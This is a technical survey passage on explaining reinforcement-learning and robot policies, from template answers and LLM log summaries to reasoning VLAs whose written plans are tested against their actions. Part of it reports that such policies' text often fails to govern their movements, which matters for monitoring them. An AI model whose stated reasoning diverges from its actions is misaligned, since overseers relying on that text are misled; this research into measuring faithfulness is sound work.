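Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, answered people's questions with templates instead of a language model. Their program recognises a few forms of question: "When do you ...?", "What do you do when ...?" and "Why didn't you ...?" Each form has its own answer template, which the program completes with a logical description of the relevant states.

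The description consists of *predicates*, yes-or-no tests that a developer writes in advance and names in plain English, such as "a part is in front of me". The program can run each test on any recorded state and print its name in a sentence.

Suppose someone asks an inspection robot, "When do you inspect a part?" The program matches this to the first form and takes "inspect a part" as the action. It finds the recorded states in which the policy chose that action, then evaluates every predicate in those states and in all the others. With three invented predicates, the result might look like this:

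| Part in front | Already inspected | Safety gate open | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Inspected the part |
| Yes | No | Yes | Never observed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Something else |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Something else |
| No | No | No | Something else |
| No | No | Yes | Something else |

The program needs a description that is true in the first row and false wherever the robot did something else. It could simply copy out the first row, with all three conditions. But there is a shorter description that also fits:

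$$\text{part in front} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{already inspected}$$

The formula needs both conditions, because each one alone also covers rows in which the robot did something else. The template turns the formula into "I inspect a part when it is in front of me and I have not already inspected it." The standard way to find such a formula is to merge rows that have the same outcome and differ in only one predicate, drop that predicate, and repeat until no more rows can be merged.

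Here the program can leave out the gate only by counting the second row as an inspection, although nobody has seen the robot with an uninspected part and an open gate. The short answer therefore implies, without evidence, that the robot would inspect the part with the gate open. A cautious program would keep the gate in the sentence, which makes the answer longer.

The program answers the other forms of question using the same table. For "Why didn't you inspect that part?", it compares the current state with the description and reports the condition that fails, such as "because I have already inspected it". For "What do you do when the gate is open?", it selects the matching states and lists the actions taken there. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* still uses these forms, answering "When", "Why Not" and "What" questions about teams of robots, and also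 summarizes the order of their tasks.

Sentences filled in from a template contain only what is in the table, so they never include an invented motive. However, their vocabulary is limited and the answers are often clumsy. Twenty predicates give more than a million possible rows, and the shortest formula for a complicated policy may be a long chain of "and" and "or" that is hard to read.

### Asking a language model to summarize a log

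A language model can write more naturally, and nobody has to decide in advance which patterns it may mention. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used one to describe whole policies in a few paragraphs. Their method works like this:

1. The policy plays 50 episodes. At every step, one program describes the observation in words, for example that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. Another names the action, such as "move forward". The log also records the episode, the step and the reward so far.
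2. The log goes into a prompt, together with a description of the task and a list of topics to cover, such as recurring patterns, success rates and how the agent deals with obstacles.
3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes ten drafts.
4. Another network converts each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program averages the ten embeddings, ranks the drafts by their distance from the average, and keeps the fifth closest.

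If $T_i$ is a draft and $\phi(T_i)$ its embedding, the average $c$ and the distances $d_i$ are

$$c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert$$

Admoni and colleagues found that drafts near the average tend to make general statements, while those far from it include details that apply only in particular situations. The program keeps the fifth-closest draft as a compromise. The distance only measures how typical a draft is of the ten, and the program never compares the drafts with the log at this stage, so a mistake that appears in all ten will also appear in the summary.

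The agents acted in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door within 70 steps. The researchers summarized the behaviour of three agents on this task: one with a wide view, one that could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one that moved at random. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the agent with the 3-by-3 view moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, keeping to the right-hand wall. It described the random agent's behaviour as unstructured.

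The newer version in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) adds Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. A single episode can produce more text than the language model can take in at once, so the program splits the log into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries. A behaviour that appears in only one part could be lost in either round of summarizing.

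### What the experts agreed with

To check the language model's summaries, six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers broke all the summaries into separate points and counted matches, with 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one.

*Recall* is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the generated summary. If an expert made six points and the summary matched four of them fully and one partly, recall would be 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. *Precision* is the share of the generated points that the expert agreed with, including points the expert had not thought of but accepted after reading.

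In the March 2025 version, which covered six agents, mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819. In the newest version, they are 0.840 and 0.839. The averages rose because the researchers added two Crafter agents with high scores. The original six agents' scores are unchanged.

The scores behind these averages also varied widely between experts. For the agent with the wide view, recall was 0.50 against one expert's summary and 0.92 against another's. People who watch the same video evidently notice different things, so a low score against one expert doesn't prove that the summary being scored missed something important.

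Every expert rejected the language model's statement that an agent crossing a grid with walls in it frequently checks for walls in its path and in the tiles next to it. A MiniGrid agent can move, turn and handle objects, but it has no action for checking, because the walls are part of each observation. Perhaps the captions mentioned walls so often that the model described the contents of the log as something the agent was doing.

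Other mistakes are harder to catch from two minutes of video. The March 2025 paper prints a full summary of the agent with the wide view. The summary refers to 70 episodes although the log had 50; the number 70 appears in the prompt as the maximum number of steps. The summary also says the agent has a limited range of perception and has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, but Admoni and colleagues say this agent can see every cell in front of it. Their prompt had asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision and had added that the agent might see only part of the grid, which presumably encouraged the error. The summary ends by suggesting a wider field of vision, so a developer who trusted it could waste time on a problem the agent doesn't have.

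Admoni and colleagues also compare claims in the summaries with performance figures. They pair the claim that this agent turns towards the nearest key or door with its success rate of 93%. The success rate is weak support for the claim, because an agent that took a roundabout route could succeed just as often. Counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door would test the claim directly, and the log already contains the data. Most people in a separate trial preferred the summaries to video clips, but their preference doesn't show whether the claims are true.

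### Giving the language model a decision path

An engineer often wants to know about a single action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains one action at a time by giving a language model a simplified copy of the policy. The method needs only examples of states and the actions the policy takes in them, so it works for any kind of policy.

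The copy is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. The researchers train it to imitate the policy. A tree trained only on the policy's own rollouts would have no examples to follow after its first mistake, so the researchers also collect states that the tree itself reaches and record what the policy would do there. They need to be able to query the policy during training, but they don't need to look inside it.

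To explain an action, the program starts at the top of the tree and records each test on the way down to that action. This list of tests is the *decision path*. The program translates it into plain text and puts it in a prompt with a description of the environment and a few worked examples. The language model then writes the explanation.

In one of the researchers' examples, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a simulated search and rescue mission across a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer moves east, which could be a step towards an unexplored room or towards some rubble. If the tests on the path mostly check which rooms the team has explored, the engineer is probably searching. If they mostly check where the rubble is, it is probably on its way to clear some.

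The researchers tested this with three hand-written policies whose aims they knew. *Search* explores every room before doing anything else, *Rescue* deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, and *Fixed* follows a set route and ignores both. GPT-4 received either the decision path, a sample of the policy's states and actions, or no evidence about the policy at all. An expert then checked how often its explanation named the right strategy:

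| Evidence given to GPT-4 | Rescue, ambiguous moves | Search, ambiguous moves | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 70% | 0% | 0% |

For each policy, the expert checked 20 explanations of ambiguous moves, which are moves that fit both Search and Rescue. Without a path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people. This was a sensible guess, and the explanations looked quite good when it was true. Giving GPT-4 a sample of real behaviour did almost nothing to correct the assumption when it was false. SySLLM may be less vulnerable, since it gives the language model 50 complete episodes and a question about general behaviour, but this result is a good reason to worry about any method that relies on a language model to interpret a log.

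Even with the decision path, when a Search agent was heading to a distant goal, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time but the right destination only 25% of the time. A reader would learn that the engineer was exploring but would often expect it to go to the wrong room.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next move from its own explanation. For the Fixed policy, its predictions were right more often with the sample of states and actions (65%) than with the decision path (40%), even though it almost never identified the strategy from the sample. It recognized that the agent kept moving north and south and predicted more of the same, but the reasons it gave were wrong every time. With the path, it usually recognized that the agent was following a set route but couldn't tell where the route went next, because a path contains only the tests behind the current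 action.

The researchers knew what the three hand-written policies were for, so they could judge the explanations more confidently than anyone could judge explanations of a neural network. But hand-written policies follow clear rules, which a decision tree can copy easily. A neural policy that responds to a mixture of many inputs might need an enormous tree, or a small tree might copy it badly. The method also needs inputs such as "room explored: yes", so in its present form it can't explain a policy that works from camera images.

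### Can people use these explanations?

The researchers then tested 29 university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent in the search and rescue task and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The explanation came from GPT-4 given a decision path, GPT-4 given a sample of states and actions, a plain printout of the path, or a human expert.

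People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the printout or no explanation. The paper reports odds ratios of about 4, 14 and 18 for these comparisons, but the main text and the appendix assign them differently. One gives the smallest ratio to the comparison with no explanation, and the other gives it to the comparison with the printout. The explanations clearly helped, but this discrepancy leaves it unclear how much the language model added to the path alone.

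The path-based explanations and the human expert's did not differ significantly in how often they led to correct predictions. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because the comparison depends on only 16 pairs of answers in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't. When people compared the texts side by side, they clearly preferred the expert's.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. They predicted much better with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, but did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent.

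Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people notice *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. They found no significant link between the explanations that contained hallucinations and the ones people marked, and they conclude that people can't reliably detect them. The data are too limited for such a firm conclusion, because the odds ratio was 1.6 with a standard error so large that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. Still, it would be unwise to rely on readers to catch the errors. GPT-4 hallucinated far less when given a decision path, so giving the model better evidence at the start is the safer remedy.

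### Training a model to explain

SySLLM and the decision-path method both use a language model without further training. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model to explain a particular policy. They judge an explanation by whether a reader can work out from it what the agent did.

The explaining model receives the context of a decision but not the decision itself. In StarCraft, a strategy game, the context is the preceding states, actions and rewards. The model writes out its reasoning about what the agent will do. A second language model, which stands in for the reader, receives the context and the reasoning and scores every possible action. If the agent's real action gets a high score, the reasoning was useful as an explanation and earns a high reward.

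Stand-in readers make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues don't use their scores directly. They train a *flow-matching model*, which turns random numbers into realistic data by moving them step by step in directions it has learned. Here the data are the reader's scores, one for each possible action. With $z_0$ for the random numbers and $z_1$ for a set of real scores, training minimises

$$\big\lVert (z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t \mid c, y) \big\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$$

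The context is $c$, the explanation is $y$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the random numbers to 1 at the scores. The network $\varphi$ learns which way to move from any point on the straight line between the random numbers and the scores. Different random numbers can lead to different scores, much as different people may judge the same explanation differently. The reward is the average score of the agent's real action over several random starting points.

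Each sentence also gets its own reward, equal to the change it makes to the score. If the score of the real action rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after the second sentence and falls to 0.45 after the third, the second sentence gets a reward of 0.2 and the third gets -0.05. This discourages padding that misleads the reader.

Yang and colleagues support the extra step with a mathematical argument. Suppose a stand-in reader's scores equal a person's scores plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $n$ possible actions, a model that learns directly from the noisy scores can be wrong by about $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_r$, even if it fits them perfectly. For the flow-matching model, the corresponding limit is

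$$L\sqrt{n}\,\lvert \sigma - \sigma_r \rvert$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers it starts from and $L$ is usually close to 1. With four actions, $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the limit drops from 2 to 0.4. But nobody knows the true $\sigma_r$, and the argument assumes that the errors are random. GPT-4's habit of seeing rescue everywhere is a different kind of error, because it always points the same way, and this calculation gives no assurance that the flow-matching model would remove it.

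The researchers gave the explanations to GPT-4o, another language model, and counted how often it inferred the agent's real action. In StarCraft it succeeded with 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the researchers used the stand-in readers' scores directly as rewards and 72.2% for the best competing training method. An explanation could score well just by naming the action, so the researchers also blanked out any action it mentioned. Accuracy fell only to 74.3%, which suggests that most of the information came from the reasoning.

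A further test had 45 participants, but the results in the main text are for MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. People who read the trained model's explanations picked the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the next best method. That is a big improvement, but a clear solution to a maths problem is enough for a reader to calculate the answer. A clear description of a robot arm's behaviour must also be accurate before a reader can use it to predict what the arm will do.

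Hiding the action from the explaining model keeps it from merely restating what happened, but the model then has to predict the action correctly before it can explain it. People mostly ask for explanations when a robot does something unexpected, and in those cases the model is likely to give good reasons for an action the robot didn't take.

The reward also depends on a reader model, in Lage and colleagues' sense of the term, which here is another language model. Training favours explanations that lead this reader to the right action. If a StarCraft unit with low health retreats because an enemy is close, an explanation that cites its low health will earn just as much reward. Training therefore improves fidelity but has no direct way of improving faithfulness.

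### Where errors enter

A missing predicate is the easiest error to detect. Suppose the inspection robot inspects only metal parts, but the developer never wrote a predicate for metal. The table will have a row in which an uninspected part is in front of the robot and the gate is closed, and the robot inspects the part in 60 of 100 cases. No formula built from the three predicates can separate those 60 cases from the other 40. The program can report the conflict, so the developer knows something is missing.

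When a caption omits the deciding feature, a language model is more likely to hide the omission. Suppose the door-opening arm backs away from greasy handles, but the captions never mention grease. The same caption will sometimes precede a pull and sometimes a retreat, and the model has to write something about the difference. In the printed SySLLM summary, the model attributed variation in the agent's behaviour to possible exploration, which might help the agent find better routes. But the agent had already finished training, so it could not learn from what it found.

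Captions are also unusually reliable in MiniGrid, because the program writes them from the game's exact internal state. A robot with a camera would need a vision-language model to write them, which Admoni and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Any object the vision-language model leaves out would also be missing from everything the language model wrote afterwards.

Some behaviour never gets into the log. If the arm drops its hook in one episode out of 100, the chance that 50 episodes contain no example is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. A developer would need about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. For Crafter, the researchers logged five episodes per agent, so they would have about a 59% chance of missing something that happens in one episode out of ten. Episodes recorded in an empty room also can't show what the arm does next to a glass, however many there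 are.

A summary can also omit failures that are in the log. The wide-view agent failed to open the door in about 7% of episodes, so its log probably contained three or four failures. The prompt included a request for success rates, but the printed summary gives only how long the agent takes when it succeeds.

Invented motives are the hardest errors to find, because they can fit the recorded behaviour. In one of the Crafter summaries, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that an agent that picks its actions at random tries to craft objects without understanding what it needs, and fails to learn from its mistakes. It also called the agent predictable, which is true only in the sense that the agent consistently achieves very little. The summary describes the poor results accurately, but the agent isn't trying to craft or understand anything. The experts gave this summary the highest precision of all eight.

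In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) acknowledges that as explanations become more fluent and abstract, it gets harder to tell whether they match an agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. People explain the behaviour of pets and of each other with rough theories that may be wrong about the details, and can still plan around that behaviour. This is a fair point for someone who needs to stay out of a robot's way, but it doesn't help an engineer who is about to replace a joint based on a written explanation that the joint is at fault.

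Some claims can be checked automatically. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts written explanations into explicit rules, then improves and evaluates them. Once "it turns towards the nearest key" is a rule, a program can check it against new rollouts and count how often the agent does what the rule predicts. This count measures fidelity, so it would reveal a false description of what the arm does at the door. But testing whether the arm backs away because of the grease requires wiping the handle, changing nothing else, and running the policy again.

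## Sentences a policy writes before it acts

A VLA that uses embodied chain of thought writes text just before it moves, then uses that text and the camera images to choose an action. If the door-opening arm did this, it might write "The hook is on the handle. Next, pull the door." Zawalski and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, and researchers call a VLA that works this way a *reasoning VLA*.

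The sentences were mainly meant to make robots perform better, but people can read them too. Although the policy writes them itself, how far readers should trust them as its plan depends on how much they affect the robot's movement.

### How a policy learns to write first

Recordings of robots at work seldom include text of this kind, so developers have to add it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of simulated tasks from LIBERO. Gemini, a vision-language model, divided the task in each video into steps and gave each step a sentence and an end time. The researchers checked the results by hand. The resulting training data had a short text at the start of each step, giving the whole plan, what the robot had done so far, and what it had to do now.

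They trained an existing VLA, called π0, on the text and the movements together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

The first term is large when the network gives the annotated words a low probability, and the second is large when its movements differ from the recorded ones. Wu and colleagues weighted the two terms equally. The network also learned to output one of two markers, one before text and the other before a movement, so its own output determines when it stops to update its plan.

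With $o$ for the observation, including the instruction, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the action, a reasoning VLA factorises as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\;\pi(z \mid o)$$

The policy writes text $z$ from the observation, then chooses action $a$ from both the text and the observation. Information can get from the camera to the arm through the text or directly. Unlike the low-level network in *Dot-to-Dot*, a reasoning VLA doesn't have to rely on the intermediate step. It would struggle without the direct path, since "pull the door" doesn't specify where the handle is.

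As with MolmoAct's paths, though, the network could learn to ignore the text and predict the movement from the image and instruction alone. Later, in an unfamiliar situation, it might write that the door is stuck and the arm should let go, then make the arm pull anyway, because every similar image in training was followed by a pull.

A researcher can ask three different questions about such a policy:

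| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Does the action carry out the text? | Run the policy and compare the result with what it wrote |
| Does changing the text change the action? | Replace the text, keep everything else the same, and compare the two actions |
| Does the action change in the direction the new text calls for? | Compare the new action with the new text |

A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An arm that always writes "pull the door" and always pulls it does what its text says, but it might pull the door even if the text said something else. An arm whose grip changes when someone replaces the text with nonsense is sensitive to the text without following it. People who want to correct a robot by correcting its text need the robot to do what the new text says.

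### Correct plans that the robot fails to carry out

Wu and colleagues found that their policy was much better at writing plans than at carrying them out. On familiar tasks, the version trained on the smallest dataset wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures happened because the movement didn't achieve what the plan specified. In one example, the next step in the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper picked up the cream cheese.

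Their remedy, SEAL, leaves the trained policy alone and adds a selection process:

1. After writing its next step, the policy generates up to ten candidate movements. Each one continues until the policy would stop to write again, so they differ in length.
2. A simulator plays out every candidate. It has to do this while the policy is still generating, because the policy needs an image of each result before it can choose the next action.
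3. Another model, GPT-4o, receives the first image of the episode, the last image of the candidate and the written step, and judges whether the robot has achieved the step. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

With SEAL, the policy succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, and in more than 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. When they changed the camera position and the background, success fell to 45%, still over 17 points above the next best method. SEAL also helped with new combinations of learned skills, such as putting A and C in a basket after training on "A and B" and on "C". On the harder of these tasks, using ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15 points.

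These gains depend on almost perfect predictions of what each candidate would do, which the researchers got by running copies of the same simulator in which they tested the robot. A real robot would need a learned simulator, and learned simulators make errors. GPT-4o also looks only at the first and last images, so it would approve a movement that bumped into something on the way and left no visible trace. If all ten candidates that the policy generates are bad, the chosen one will be bad too.

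SEAL makes the text a better prediction of what the robot will do. It also gives the text some influence over the robot's actions. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the written step, GPT-4o would look for a candidate movement that ends with the butter in the gripper. But this influence comes from GPT-4o's role as the selector, and the policy that proposes the movements may rely on its text as little as before.

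### What happens when someone replaces the text

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested whether a driving model uses the text it writes before it decides. They replaced the text and left the images and the network's weights unchanged. In one task, the model had to find its way around underground car parks and answer with a command such as "turn right". With its own text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.14%. With a fixed text that didn't match the situation, the score fell to 11.84%.

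In a subtler version, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own description of the scene but randomly inverted the directions in it. The score was 16.80%. Since only the directions had changed, the commands presumably followed the inverted ones. They conclude that the text has a strong causal influence on the decision.

This is convincing for the commands, but the task makes it easy for the text to affect them. In the printed example, the text ends by stating the decision to turn right and the command repeats it, so a model could do well by copying its own last sentence.

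The second task was harder to solve by copying. The model had to output five waypoints leading to a target, such as a parked car. The mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and inverted directions raised it to 1.88. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the text contributes to the correct answer $d$:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, p, r) - \log p(d \mid v, p, \tilde r)$$

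Here $v$ is the image, $p$ the prompt, $r$ the text, and $\tilde r$ meaningless filler of the same length. A value near zero means the model hardly uses the text. The average was 1.81 for commands and 0.09 for waypoints, so the same kind of model depended heavily on its text when it answered in words but very little when it predicted where the car would go, which is what a pedestrian needs to know.

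Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran a similar experiment on DeepThinkVLA, a robot arm policy that writes new text before every ten time steps of movement. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with eight kinds of text. In four of these kinds, they inverted one type of statement and left the rest unchanged, for example changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding".

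| Text given to the policy | Task success | Edited movements with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86.0% | – |
| Corrected | 89.0% | 19.1% |
| Inverted: whether it is holding something | 87.0% | 26.7% |
| Inverted: which object | 87.0% | 25.8% |
| Inverted: where things are | 88.0% | 24.2% |
| Inverted: what to do next | 91.0% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| None | 91.0% | 18.6% |

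None of the differences in success is statistically significant, so the results don't show that gibberish works better than correct reasoning. With 100 episodes, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points in either direction, but it does rule out a collapse like the one in Lin and colleagues' car parks.

Editing the text changed DeepThinkVLA's actions, but not in the way the new text called for. The gripper command differed from the original run in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited movements, though part of this may be timing, since an arm that reaches a cup slightly later will also close its gripper later. Gibberish changed the commands about as often as corrected text did. If the arm followed the text, changing "grasp" to "release" should ruin a task that involves picking something up, but on average it changed how far the gripper approached the target object by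 0.1 mm.

Ordinary runs support the same conclusion. Over 1,509 episodes, 81% of the texts expressed an intention to grasp or release something. In the movement that followed, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and by no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. The cases with little or no movement are weak evidence of a mismatch, because an arm that is still 20 cm from a cup has no reason to close its gripper yet. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

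### Correcting the text to correct the robot

Karnik and colleagues asked whether the arm follows its text because, if it does, a monitor that spots and fixes a mistake in the text in time might prevent the mistake in the movement. They trained a separate network to estimate, from the image and the words so far, how likely the text is to turn out correct. When the estimate is low, their method, TRUST, steers the policy towards words more likely to lead to a correct text, without changing the policy's weights. A vision-language model judges which texts are correct, and a second one, used on a smaller sample of driving scenes, confirmed that TRUST improved the texts.

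With DeepThinkVLA, TRUST raised the accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the new texts affected individual episodes but didn't help overall.

With the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the driving improved too. On the 300 simulated clips where the original policy had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 clips, the fall in collisions from 16.2% to 15.3% was not significant, but the car stayed closer to the recorded route. The policy and the clips were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the text.

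In one successful correction, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green. The researchers replaced this with text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, and the predicted path slowed towards a stop.

### How far the results conflict

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its policy's text does affect its actions. The policy first learned to imitate annotated recordings, then practised in a simulator, where it earned a reward for completing tasks and a small one for using the right text format. It earned no reward for writing true text. Yin and colleagues argue that the simulator practice causally aligns the text with success, because it favours whole sequences of text and action that succeed.

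Their main evidence comes from a test with altered limits on the simulated arm's joints:

| Policy | Drop in success with altered joints |
|---|---|
| A related policy that writes no text | 31.6 points |
| DeepThinkVLA after imitation only | 32.0 points |
| DeepThinkVLA after both stages | 24.4 points |
| The same, with its text masked | 27.7 points |

After imitation alone, writing text did not visibly protect the policy against the change. After both stages, the policy performed better under the change. Masking the text removed 3.3 of the 7.6 points it had gained, so more than half of the improvement remained without the text.

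In another comparison, a version trained and run without text succeeded in 93.8% of ordinary LIBERO tests, compared with 97.0% for the full policy. This shows that text helps, but it may do so by teaching the network better internal features during training rather than by guiding the arm at run time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is functional, not mechanistic.

The two sets of numbers for DeepThinkVLA are compatible. Karnik and colleagues didn't alter the joints, and they could easily have missed a benefit of three points with only 100 episodes. The two groups disagree about what the numbers mean. Yin and colleagues describe the text as a planning signal, but their masking test removes the text rather than changing its meaning, and the presence of text could help a little even if the arm doesn't follow its content. Karnik and colleagues did change the meaning, and the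 arm didn't follow, so their test is better evidence on whether a person can read the text as a plan.

It is still unclear whether DeepThinkVLA is sensitive to the names of objects in its text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), an earlier study cited by Karnik and colleagues, found that it is, but that it is not sensitive to the order of steps or to words about position. In their own test, Karnik and colleagues found that inverting object names had no significant effect on success.

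The conflict with Lin and colleagues is also smaller than "strong causal influence" suggests. They found a large effect on commands in words but a small one on waypoints, and DeepThinkVLA outputs movements. Output type can't be the whole explanation, because Alpamayo 1.5 also outputs a path, and corrected text improved that path. Whether a policy follows its text seems to depend on how its developers built and trained it, so nobody can assume that it does just because it writes the text first.

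### Five consistency checks for a driving policy

Replacing text requires access to the policy and many extra runs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a property that a program can check in ordinary outputs and use in training.

The researchers first asked whether training a policy to drive better also improves its text. An annotator compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes. One was trained only to imitate annotated examples, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each one fitted the image. Separately, they recorded which version predicted the more accurate path.

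The further-trained version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its text also improved. But its paths were often more accurate even when the text stayed the same, changed without fitting the scene any better, or got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and driving inconclusive. Some of the six categories contain few of the 200 scenes, so the study can't show much beyond the fact that better driving doesn't guarantee better text.

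They then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A policy is *mechanistically* faithful if its text causes its action. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the policy must not be able to recover its original choice from the image. *Behavioural* faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the text and actions be consistent, which a program can check from those alone.

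Their driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it is about to do, and two labels, one for speed and one for steering. It then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. Five checks compare these parts. The failures below are invented examples for a road with a cyclist ahead:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The description leaves out the cyclist |
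| Description and justification | The description mentions a cyclist, but the justification is about a red light |
| Justification and labels | The justification is to slow for the cyclist, but the label is for overtaking |
| Labels and waypoints | The label is "lane keeping", but the waypoints cross into the next lane |
| Justification and waypoints | The justification is to slow down, but the waypoints get further apart |

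The last check is needed because a label such as "speed adaptation" fits both braking and accelerating. A policy could write that the car will slow down, then speed it up, and still pass the check on labels and waypoints.

If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when two parts $u$ and $v$ are consistent and 0 when they aren't, the score for a complete output is

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

Because this is a product, one failure is enough to make it zero.

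There were too many training examples for people to make these judgements by hand, so Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 outputs, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers trained a smaller network, Pinocchio, to predict Gemini's labels, which it did with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Foutter and colleagues then trained the driving policy with a reward that combined path accuracy with Pinocchio's predictions.

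They tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| Training | Consistent on all checks | Justification fits waypoints | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reward for agreeing with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
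| Reward with Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made the text much more consistent with the path, and the path error was only about 4% higher than with a reward for path accuracy alone. Rewarding agreement with expert reasoning worked better on the first two checks, where Pinocchio makes the most mistakes. Even with Pinocchio, almost four in ten outputs failed at least one check. Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases.

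Foutter and colleagues hoped that more consistent text would help most in rare, dangerous situations. They had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes and judge whether each model's text and path were both appropriate responses. Pinocchio's were 7.6% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for the other models. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but if each scene counted once, the difference is five scenes versus three, and it matters less than how low every model scored.

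### Why consistent text may still not be the reason

A policy can pass all five checks without using its text. Suppose one part of the network works out from the image that the car should brake, and another part works out from the same image that a good text would mention the cyclist and braking. The text and the action match, but the car would have braked whatever the text was. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy must pass the checks, but they acknowledge that passing doesn't show that a policy is mechanistically faithful.

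The proof uses an idealised policy in which every stage depends only on the one before it:

$$p(z_1 \mid o)\;p(z_2 \mid z_1)\;p(z_3 \mid z_2)\;p(a \mid z_3)$$

Here $z_1$ is the description, $z_2$ the justification and $z_3$ the labels. The last factor doesn't include the observation $o$, so the car would have to choose its exact path from labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping", without any information about where the road bends. A usable policy can't fully meet this standard, so it makes more sense to ask how much the text influences the action, and in which direction.

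The proof also assumes that each stage follows correctly from the previous one. In practice, a false text can still cause an action. When Lin and colleagues inserted inverted directions, the text contradicted the image and would have failed the first check, but it apparently determined the command.

The checks reveal different problems. If the waypoints don't fit the justification, the justification is a poor explanation of the movement and a poor guide to what the car will do. If the description doesn't fit the image, the text may still be an accurate guide to a mistake the car is about to make.

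### When the action does not wait for the text

Writing takes time. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, found that it took up 53% to 70% of each decision in two reasoning VLAs they trained, and asked whether the action needs the text at all. Their policy, TacitVLA, learns to write the same text as an ordinary reasoning VLA, but the part that generates movements can't use what it writes for the current decision:

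$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid o)\;\pi(z \mid o)$$

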